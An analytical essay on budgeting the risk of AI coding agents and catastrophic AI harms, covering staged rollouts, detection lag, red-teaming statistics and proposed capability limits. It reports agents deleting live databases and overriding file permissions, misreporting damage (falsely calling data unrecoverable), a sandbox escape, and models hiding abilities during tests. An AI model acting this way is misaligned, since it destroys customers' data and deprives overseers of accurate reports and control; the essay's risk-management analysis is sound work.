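Suppose a company sells a coding agent that can change its customers' files, databases and cloud servers, and decides that the agent may cause at most one irreversible data loss per 100,000 tasks. This cap is less strict than it sounds, because at a million tasks a day it would allow ten losses a day, or 3,650 a year. There is no standard for choosing the number. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that there is also no accepted way to judge how much testing an agent needs, and that each project sets its own threshold for acceptable failures.

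### Severity classes

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files. Where they could tell whether the user had recovered, 31% of cases were easy to undo, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% were at least partly permanent. The company could build its severity classes on the same distinction, with invented allowances:

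| Severity class | Example | Allowed per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible data loss | The customer can't restore all of a deleted database | 1 |
| Leaked secret | A password or key reaches an outsider | 1 |
| Difficult recovery | The customer rebuilds a database from backups after an outage | 10 |
| Easy recovery | A programmer restores a deleted file in a few minutes | 100 |

Easy recoveries are probably much more common than public reports suggest, because few people post about a file they got back in a minute. Their frequency makes them useful as an early warning. The company should also record every deletion of live data, even if a backup made it harmless, because the same mistake can fall into any of three classes depending on the customer's backups, which the company doesn't control.

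### Why a large sample can arrive too early

By the rule of three, 300,000 tasks without an irreversible loss would bring the 95% upper bound on the loss rate down to the cap. If there is one loss, the company needs about 470,000 tasks. The tasks should come from several thousand customers, because one customer's tasks tend to fail together. An agent whose true loss rate is a tenth of the cap has a 74% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without a loss.

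A robotaxi company needs years to collect this kind of evidence on deaths, while the agent, at a million tasks a day, would complete 300,000 tasks in just over seven hours. But a robotaxi company usually learns of a crash at once, whereas a customer may not notice a missing table until someone needs it. Suppose that takes 14 days. The company deploying the agent would then see no losses when the first 300,000 tasks finished, whether the agent's rate was exactly at the cap or ten times the cap. By the time the company heard of the first loss, the agent would have completed 14 million tasks and caused 140 losses at the lower rate or 1,400 at the higher one.

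A fourteen-day lag is pessimistic for most losses. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, the affected user noticed the harm immediately in 83%, later in 10% and never in 8%. At those proportions, the company would hear of about eight of the first ten losses on the first day. But public reports overstate how quickly people notice damage, because nobody can report damage they haven't found. Agents seldom help users notice it. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was clear, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% they gave a false account. The long lag matters most for a fault that is always slow to surface, such as one that overwrites old records with plausible ones. The company can't know in advance that its agent has no such fault.

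The budget therefore has to limit how much the agent does in each detection period:

most tasks in one detection period = undiscovered losses the company accepts / upper bound on the loss rate

Suppose the company accepts ten undiscovered losses. After 300,000 clean tasks, the upper bound is 1 in 100,000, so the agent may do a million tasks in any 14 days. Applying the formula to smaller records gives the earlier stages:

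| Stage | Clean tasks needed to enter, each at least 14 days old | Upper bound on the loss rate | Most tasks in any 14 days | Tasks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000, on copies of customers' systems | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 30,000 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 7,100 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300,000 | 21,000 |
| 5 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 71,000 |

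If the agent runs at the limit of every stage and causes no losses, it enters the fifth stage after about 12 weeks. The company spends most of that time waiting for recent tasks to become old enough to count.

At a million tasks a day, the company could keep undiscovered losses to ten either by making the agent 14 times safer than the cap requires or by cutting the time it takes to find a loss from 14 days to one. Finding losses faster is probably easier, and the company could do it by counting the rows in a customer's tables after each task and regularly checking that the backups work.

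The limit on tasks also has to hold in practice. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, describes a schedule that was supposed to stop after 17 runs but started 116, according to the user's logs. The company should enforce its limit in software that the agent can't change.

### When to pause

For its stopping boundary, the company could run two sequential tests, one for a loss rate of twice the cap and one for ten times the cap. If the two share a 5% chance of a false alarm, the rollout pauses at these counts:

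| Tasks at least 14 days old | Losses expected at the cap | Pause at |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 20 |

Fewer losses than this don't stop the rollout, but they raise the number of tasks the agent needs for the next stage. The company should count losses from more recent tasks as soon as it learns of them, even though this makes false alarms slightly more likely. After even a single loss, if the company understands how it happened and other customers have the same weakness, it should block the agent from taking that action for any customer until it has a fix.

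### Testing the budget on real losses

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The same command deleted the backups stored with the database, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the head of the cloud host, Railway, helped restore data within an hour of getting involved. If all the data came back, the loss was reversible, though recovery was difficult.

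The Replit case of July 2025 is similar. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. The user, Jason Lemkin, later recovered the data, although the agent had told him it was impossible. A case from July 2026 fits the top class better. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Because first accounts are often wrong, the company should put each new loss in the worst class that fits and move it down only when the customer confirms that the data is back.

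These losses happened too fast for a person to step in. In another case, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes this to links that make one folder appear inside another. For an agent doing a million tasks a day, any of these cases would be only one of the ten losses the cap allows that day. The count alone would not have led anyone to act, so the company needs the separate rule for losses it understands.

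#### Do public cases show whether agents meet the cap?

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 199 incidents involving AI agents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 72 caused real-world harm, including 32 data losses. At the cap of one loss per 100,000 tasks, agents would cause 32 losses in 3.2 million tasks. Coding agents have millions of users and have surely done far more tasks than that, which would put the rate of publicly reported losses below the cap. But if agents did 100 million tasks and only one loss in 100 became public, the true rate would be 3.2 per 100,000, over three times the cap.

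Nobody knows either number. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, list 487 events and warn that the registry can't provide failure rates because it has no data on how much agents are used. Even the count of harms needs checking. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 records they first gathered. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to human error.

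#### What happens when the same situation comes up again?

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents as experiments. In the Replit version, a user asks the agent to fix a bug. The project's tests share a database with the live site, so an agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes the live records. Current models did this in about half of the runs. In 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database instead, no records were lost.

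This result means that the cap limits how common the trap can be in customers' set-ups. If half the tasks with this trap end in an irreversible loss, the agent can meet the cap only if no more than one task in 50,000 contains the trap. A clean record with well-organised customers is weak evidence that the agent will be safe with less organised ones. The company should therefore check for shared databases before it gives the agent access, and provide passwords for live data only when the task requires them.

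Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models repeated the harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the suspected cause. The researchers chose situations in which an agent had already failed, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work. A warning that named the danger cut the harm to 2% for one model, but the person writing it must already know the danger. Requiring a user to confirm risky actions prevented all the harm, but the user was simulated and approved only what the task required, whereas real users often click yes without reading.

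### Who decides?

In the PocketOS case, Anthropic had made the model, Cursor the agent and Railway the system that let one command delete the backups, while PocketOS had chosen to use all three. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the general point that once agents work across organisations, some failures are beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls. The budget therefore needs a named owner for each decision:

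| Decision | Owner |
|---|---|
| Caps and severity classes | The company's board, after consulting customers |
| Which class a loss belongs to | A reviewer outside the product team |
| Moving to the next stage | The head of risk |
| Pausing | Any engineer on duty |
| Resuming | The head of risk, with written evidence of a fix |
| What the agent can reach, and the backups | The customer, to a minimum standard that the company checks |

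A single engineer can pause the rollout, but restarting it takes more authority, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a missed fault. The reviewer should be independent of the product team, which benefits when a loss is reclassified as less severe.

### Other proposals for budgeting an agent's risk

#### Error budgets

Google's error budgets for web services are the most established model for such a budget. Under a four-week budget at the same cap, an agent doing a million tasks a day could cause 280 losses before its team had to halt new releases. Halting releases suits web services because changes cause most outages, but it helps much less when an agent's current version is the problem, since that version keeps running. In 62 of the 72 real-world incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its job.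 The company would therefore have to restrict use of the agent as well as halt new releases.

Error budgets also assume that failures are immediately visible and equally bad. With a 14-day lag, the team would have a full count for only the first two of the four weeks. Long experience with web services doesn't show whether either assumption holds for irreversible losses.

*5-Minute Introduction*, an online guide to "delegation risk", expresses the budget in money instead. It multiplies each component's chance of failure by the damage that failure would cause, then adds up the results. In its example, a chatbot with an expected $56 of damage a month fits within a budget of $500. The figures are illustrative. The method treats a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10.

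#### The agentic autonomy budget

Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes an "agentic autonomy budget" that covers money, risk and human attention. For each task, a control system would choose the plan with the highest score:

score = expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failures − ν × human attention

The organisation chooses the weights λ, μ and ν. Bhati offers this as a concept and reports no experiments. The method requires an estimate of the expected loss for each plan, and a company lacks that estimate early in a rollout.

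The most useful part of the budget is the limit on reviewers' attention. If the agent makes 20 tool calls per task and 0.8% of them are irreversible, a million tasks a day would need 160,000 approvals. At 30 seconds each, that is full-time work for about 170 people. A company that relies on human approval has to run few enough tasks that its reviewers can read each request.

#### A reserve that each action draws down

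*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes software that gives an agent a fixed reserve and deducts from it before allowing each risky action. The software first sorts the action into one of seven classes, from reading data to making commitments to outsiders. It then estimates how much more the action could lose than a safe substitute, and adds a margin. If the reserve can cover this amount, the software deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise it carries out the substitute, such as logging a proposed deletion for someone to review. This deals with detection lag because the reserve shrinks when the agent takes the risk, not when someone discovers the loss.

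In a customer-refund simulation with only five scenarios, a fixed limit on each action let the agent use 75% of its authority, with an average loss of $287. A reserve of 700 units let it use 77%, with a loss of $147. A database test with 360 recorded runs was less encouraging. A reserve of 6,250 units blocked all of the most destructive actions, but with 6,500 units the agent carried them out in 53% of runs, and losses were almost as high as with no limit. Deleting a table required about 6,400 units, so setting the reserve amounted to deciding whether to allow that one action.

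Chen shows that total losses will stay within the total charged with 95% confidence if each charge is almost always large enough to cover its action's loss. Chen leaves testing this condition to later work, and it would be hard to meet for rare losses. The method divides the 5% chance of error equally among the actions, so with 20 actions, each charge can have at most a 0.25% chance of falling short. Setting a charge that precisely takes at least 399 comparable past cases. With a million actions, it would take about 20 million.

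#### Insurance priced from recorded runs

Insurance moves the cost of a loss to someone else. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing it from records of what an agent did for a particular customer. Fixed rules score each action, mainly on whether it is reversible and how much it could affect. The insurer combines these scores with the value of the customer's data to estimate the likely claim, then adds a charge for the worst cases.

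In a simulated set of customers, this method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per job, compared with charging everyone the same. That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation generates losses with the same kind of rules that set the prices. On 1,000 real coding runs, using the scores to help choose 19% for human review cut the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%. But the scores are weak predictors. Given one failed run and one successful run, the failed run is scored as riskier only 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

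The size of each loss is also an estimate, based on 31 public cases, because insurers have no published history of claims for AI agents. Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions. They warn that adding customers doesn't protect an insurer from a fault that affects them all at once. If a bad update costs every customer $10,000, the insurer owes $10,000 per customer, however many it has.

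Only the added reviews reduced losses in these experiments; better pricing left them unchanged. Insurance could pay customers for losses within the company's cap, but it can't replace the limit on tasks.

### What counts as evidence after an update?

All the clean tasks in the stage table belong to one version of the agent. *agent-risk* tests how much we can learn about a new version from an old log. It replays each recorded run under the new rules up to the first point where they would lead to a different action. If the actions never differ, the old outcome also holds for the new version. If the new rules would have stopped the agent, the log is still enough, as long as it shows whether the harm came before or after that point. If the agent would have taken a different action and continued, someone has to rerun the task from a saved copy of the system.

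The researchers tried this on two safety checks that refuse a risky command and let the agent try again. They would approve a check only if harm occurred in at most 25% of runs and enough tasks still succeeded. Using 7,200 old runs, they could only narrow the harm rate to 24–35% with the first check and 10–45% with the second. Rerunning just the uncertain cases gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%. Live tests then gave 28.8% and 16.5%, so the estimates would have led to the right decision on both checks. The reruns took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test.

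The old log was useless for a new model, however, because the new model never repeated a whole recorded run in 99 attempts, and all 99 cases remained open. The experiments also used a single family of models in test environments where harm was common. Nobody has shown that the method works for losses as rare as one in 100,000, and customers may not let the company keep copies of their systems for reruns.

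The safest rule is to start each new model at the first stage while most customers keep the old one. If reaching the fifth stage takes 12 weeks, a company that releases a new model every two months would never get one there. If the company found losses within a day, reaching that stage would take about six days.

Testing a new model on the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt can catch some faults before the model reaches any customer. Running the whole set costs between $0.54 and $47 per model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 usable incidents, compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models. It avoided five mistakes that most of the others made. A good result is limited evidence, because a model that completes 15 clean runs of one incident could still cause the same harm up to about 20% of the time.

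### What developers and regulators do now

Developers mostly control coding agents through permissions. In the versions that Zhong and colleagues compared, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before changing a project's files, while Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor did not. Only Codex CLI and Cursor ran commands in a restricted environment by default, and both could ask the user to lift the restriction if a command failed. Agents also bypassed file permissions by making the same change through a command, a weakness that contributed to 77 of the 290 reports.

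Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and undid it, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. The file system makes many otherwise irreversible losses easy to undo, so it could reduce the risk counted against the budget more than a better model would. But it covers only files on the user's own computer, so it would not have protected the PocketOS database.

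Some developers also release agents in stages, although a cap on users limits exposure only loosely. Anthropic began its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and later opened it to more. Third parties are also starting to assess agents. *agent-risk* cites an insurance policy for agents from the voice company ElevenLabs in February 2026 and a security and reliability certificate for Cursor in August, four months after the PocketOS deletion.

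Reporting rules focus on greater harms. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but these mainly involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers serious harm to property, which might include a customer's database, and generally gives developers 15 days to report such harm after they learn of it. If detection takes 14 days, a regulator might first hear of a fault after 29 days. At a million tasks a day and a loss rate at the cap, the agent would have caused 290 losses by then.

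No developer appears to publish both how much its coding agent is used and how much harm it does to customers. Anthropic's study of tool calls measured only use, and Anthropic's search of transcripts counted only break-ins to outside systems, all of which happened during tests. To check the cap in this example, outsiders would need the number of tasks, the number of losses in each class and how long each loss took to discover.

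## Which harms cannot be budgeted from experience?

Outsiders could check a cap on lost databases if they had counts of tasks and losses, because such losses happen often enough to count and are small enough to survive. AI systems could also cause harms that nobody could safely learn about by counting them, such as helping someone release a dangerous virus.

### The conditions for learning from use

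A company can learn safely from use if the damage from any one harmful event is bounded, people notice the events, the events are roughly independent, and people survive them well enough to correct the cause. Lost databases mostly meet these conditions, but a catastrophe may meet none of them.

Suppose each irreversible loss in the coding agent example costs $10,000. At a million tasks a day, an agent exactly at its cap causes 3,650 losses a year, costing $36.5 million. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone uses the agent to attack a power grid and does $100 billion of damage. That adds $100 million a year in expected damage, nearly three times the cost of the routine losses. But there is a 99% chance that ten years pass without such an attack. After ten years without one, the company would know the rate of routine losses to within about 1%, but its record would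 leave out almost three-quarters of the expected harm.

The rule of three doesn't help because it bounds only how often harm happens, not how bad it is. After 300,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on the rate is one event in 100,000 tasks. The expected loss is then at most 10 cents per task if an event can cost up to $10,000, but it could be as high as $1 million per task if an event can cost $100 billion.

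Someone also has to notice the harm and trace it to the system. If a terrorist uses a model's answers to build a weapon two years later, the developer will have counted those conversations as harmless. The coding agent's final stage allowed a million tasks in each 14-day detection period. If detection took two years, the agent would be allowed only a million tasks in two years, or about 1,400 a day.

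Shared faults can make a record look clean for a long time. At a million tasks a day, an average of one loss per 100,000 tasks usually means about ten losses a day. It could also mean that a common-cause failure ruins all million tasks on one day in 100,000 and nothing goes wrong on the other days. The average rate is the same, but in the second case the company would have a 96% chance of going ten years without a loss.

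A stopping boundary works only if stopping the rollout also stops the harm. But a virus keeps spreading after a company withdraws the model that helped make it, and a company can't recall a model that thieves have copied. If even one event is intolerable, the boundary has to be zero events. The record stays at zero until the first catastrophe, so the boundary can't trigger a stop in time to prevent it.

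Smaller incidents can still give a warning. OpenAI reported that in September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). People noticed this near miss and could correct it. But as with robotaxis' near misses, counting such escapes doesn't give a rate of disasters.

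### How much a clean test can prove

Developers also look for dangerous behaviour before release through red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much can be concluded when testers find no harmful output. As in a small drug trial, they can miss a rare harm by chance. If a model responds harmfully to a share p of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful responses to n prompts is (1 − p)^n.

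A model that sometimes causes harm can still pass a test if it causes none on the prompts tried. Kaur calls the chance of this the probability of false certification. For a harm rate of 1%, a test needs 299 prompts to bring that probability just below 5%. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995. Seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviews have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100, so a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 12% chance of passing it.

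Kaur then asks how far a clean record should change someone's mind. As in Wald's sequential test, the calculation compares two explanations, here a harm rate of p and an acceptable rate half as high:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

A clean record over n prompts multiplies the odds that the model has the higher rate, p, by e^(−np/2). One of Kaur's evidence standards requires a clean record to at least halve those odds. The odds halve when p = 2 ln 2 / n, or about 1.4/n. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that testers could feasibly run, so a clean record can't meet this standard for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000.

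The evidence weakens gradually around that point. With 100,000 clean prompts, the odds fall by 39% for a rate of 1 in 100,000 and by 5% for a rate of 1 in a million. The boundary would be half as high, at 0.7 in 100,000, if the alternative were a model that never responds harmfully. Neither comparison helps to assess a harm that arises once in ten million prompts.

Stricter standards need more prompts:

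| What a clean record achieves | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keeps false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divides the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The standard should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the evidence has to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. For a catastrophe a million times as bad as a delay, the factor is a million. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that would take about 2.8 million clean prompts. The worst harms therefore need the most evidence. If they are also the rarest, they need even more clean prompts, because each one provides less evidence.

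When harm is rare, one harmful response is much more informative than a clean record. At a suspected rate of 1 in 100,000, 520 clean prompts barely change the odds, while one harmful response among them almost doubles the odds of the higher rate. Red-teaming can therefore reveal a rare danger, even though it could never rule one out.

#### When prompts are not independent

Test sets often contain many variations on the same template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If each template has 25 variations whose results have a correlation of 0.1, then 100,000 prompts provide about as much information as 29,000 independent ones. The boundary under Kaur's first standard then rises from 1.4 to about 4.7 in 100,000.

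Testing each prompt several times causes a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that testers had flagged 4 of 328 prompts, but the model had responded to each prompt five times, so readers can't work out what share of the responses was harmful.

Even when test prompts are independent, their results are evidence only about prompts of the same kind. Kaur compared two well-known test sets with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A model may also behave better when it detects signs of a test.

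#### Better tests instead of bigger ones

By this formula, a test set doesn't need to be huge if the test draws harmful output much more often from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. Suppose an expert who attacks a model for a week succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the expert fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds of danger by nine. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence.

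An expert who succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones is far less useful. Five failures by this expert divide the odds that a model is dangerous by only 7.6, which is less than a single failure by the first expert does. A developer that reports only one of these success rates therefore leaves out information readers need. An expert's week of attacks counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert writes, because each attempt builds on the last.

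These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To learn how often an attack works on dangerous models, testers need a model they know is dangerous. If no model has yet had the ability in question, they can't calibrate the test. For rare harms, Kaur wants developers to state that clean test results can't certify safety and to name the other evidence they rely on.

### Capability thresholds and safety cases

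For catastrophic harms, developers mostly assess what a model could do, rather than how often it does harm. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. One such threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The safeguards may include filters on requests, tighter security around the model's files and closer monitoring. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a well-known example of this approach.

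A threshold can trigger safeguards before anyone is hurt and can apply while a model is still inside the company. But it doesn't scale with exposure, and exposure still matters once a model is capable of the harm. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 10,000, about one would get through per century at 100 such requests a year, compared with 100 every year at a million.

Developers must also be able to tell when a model has reached the threshold. The evaluation organisation METR finds this increasingly difficult for the abilities that matter in AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

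A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Like the design arguments for a new airliner, it can support a claim that no record of use could support. A developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that filters would block anyone who tried to use that ability, and that monitoring would catch whatever the filters missed.

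It is hard to tell how much these pieces of evidence add up to. Starting from even odds, seven failed attacks by Kaur's better expert would reduce the odds of danger to below one in a million, if the attacks were independent. But suppose there is a 1% chance that a dangerous model would recognise every test and hide its ability. Then clean results can't divide the odds by more than 100, however many there are. Kaur suggests that a safety case is unsound if its stated confidence is higher than all its evidence together could support, but is unsure whether that rule would work for real cases.

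### The proposed limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on when to stop making models more capable. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, usually before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Researchers show the model some text that it hasn't seen, and record the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next:

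loss = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

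On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in the post *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The proposal works like a stage gate, but it restricts the model's ability instead of its exposure, which makes sense for a harm that could happen the first time someone uses a model. However, the gates for twin-engine airliners rest on a known link between shutdowns of one engine and the loss of both, and no such link exists for perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted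 which capabilities would appear at which score.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

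| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan warns that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

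Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers this number. If a company splits the same text into 30% more tokens and its model predicts the text equally well overall, a loss of 0.90 becomes 0.69. The model's score would move from GPT-4o's level into the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, without any change in ability. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this distortion.

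Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, favour a limit despite these weaknesses. They think a company could cheat, for example with a capable model that never uses the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity on ordinary text. But they consider a number harder to manipulate than a promise to write a good safety case, and expect competent auditors to catch blatant cheating. They worry more about improved training methods that companies would discover but not use while the limit held. If a company then broke the limit, or everyone relaxed it, capability could jump suddenly, which a staged rollout is meant to prevent.

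Kaplan would track several things besides loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors embedded in the companies would verify the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* likewise promises to admit independent evaluators. These measures are closer to the feared harm than loss is, but harder to determine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

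Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a limit on exposure. As Faisal describes it, companies would wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. The delay would give evaluators time to find problems, though they couldn't find harms that appear only in wide use.

### Should catastrophic harms have a numerical limit?

None of these schemes states what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. The best reason to state it is that anyone who releases a model already accepts some probability, as Warg and colleagues argued about deaths in automated cars, and people can object to it more easily if they see the number. If a company accepts a 1% chance a year of killing ten million people, it accepts 100,000 expected deaths a year, more than twice the number of people who die on American roads. People could miss this if the company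 only described the risk as "low".

Numerical limits also let a regulator add up risks across companies. Suppose five developers each keep the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5%. A regulator that finds 5% too high has to give each company a smaller share, and can't do that with thresholds described only in words.

The objection is that a company would be inventing the estimate of its own risk. Five years without a catastrophe are 99.5% likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and 99.995% likely if it is 1 in 100,000, so five safe years are hardly evidence for one risk over the other. The estimate would come from judgement, often by people who want to release the model. The plan to keep the 737 MAX flying depended on one such judgement, about how many crews would respond correctly. A precise figure could also make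 a weak safety case look rigorous.

This objection is stronger against the estimate than against the limit. A government can choose how much risk the public should bear without data on AI, but whether a model meets that limit is a question of fact, and possibly nobody knows the answer. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and three equally credible experts put the risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The middle estimate just meets the limit, but the highest estimate pulls the average up to about 1 in 300, more than 30 times the limit. The company should then have to rule out the highest estimate with evidence about the model or its safeguards, or do without the dangerous ability, because waiting for a clean record would not show which estimate is right.
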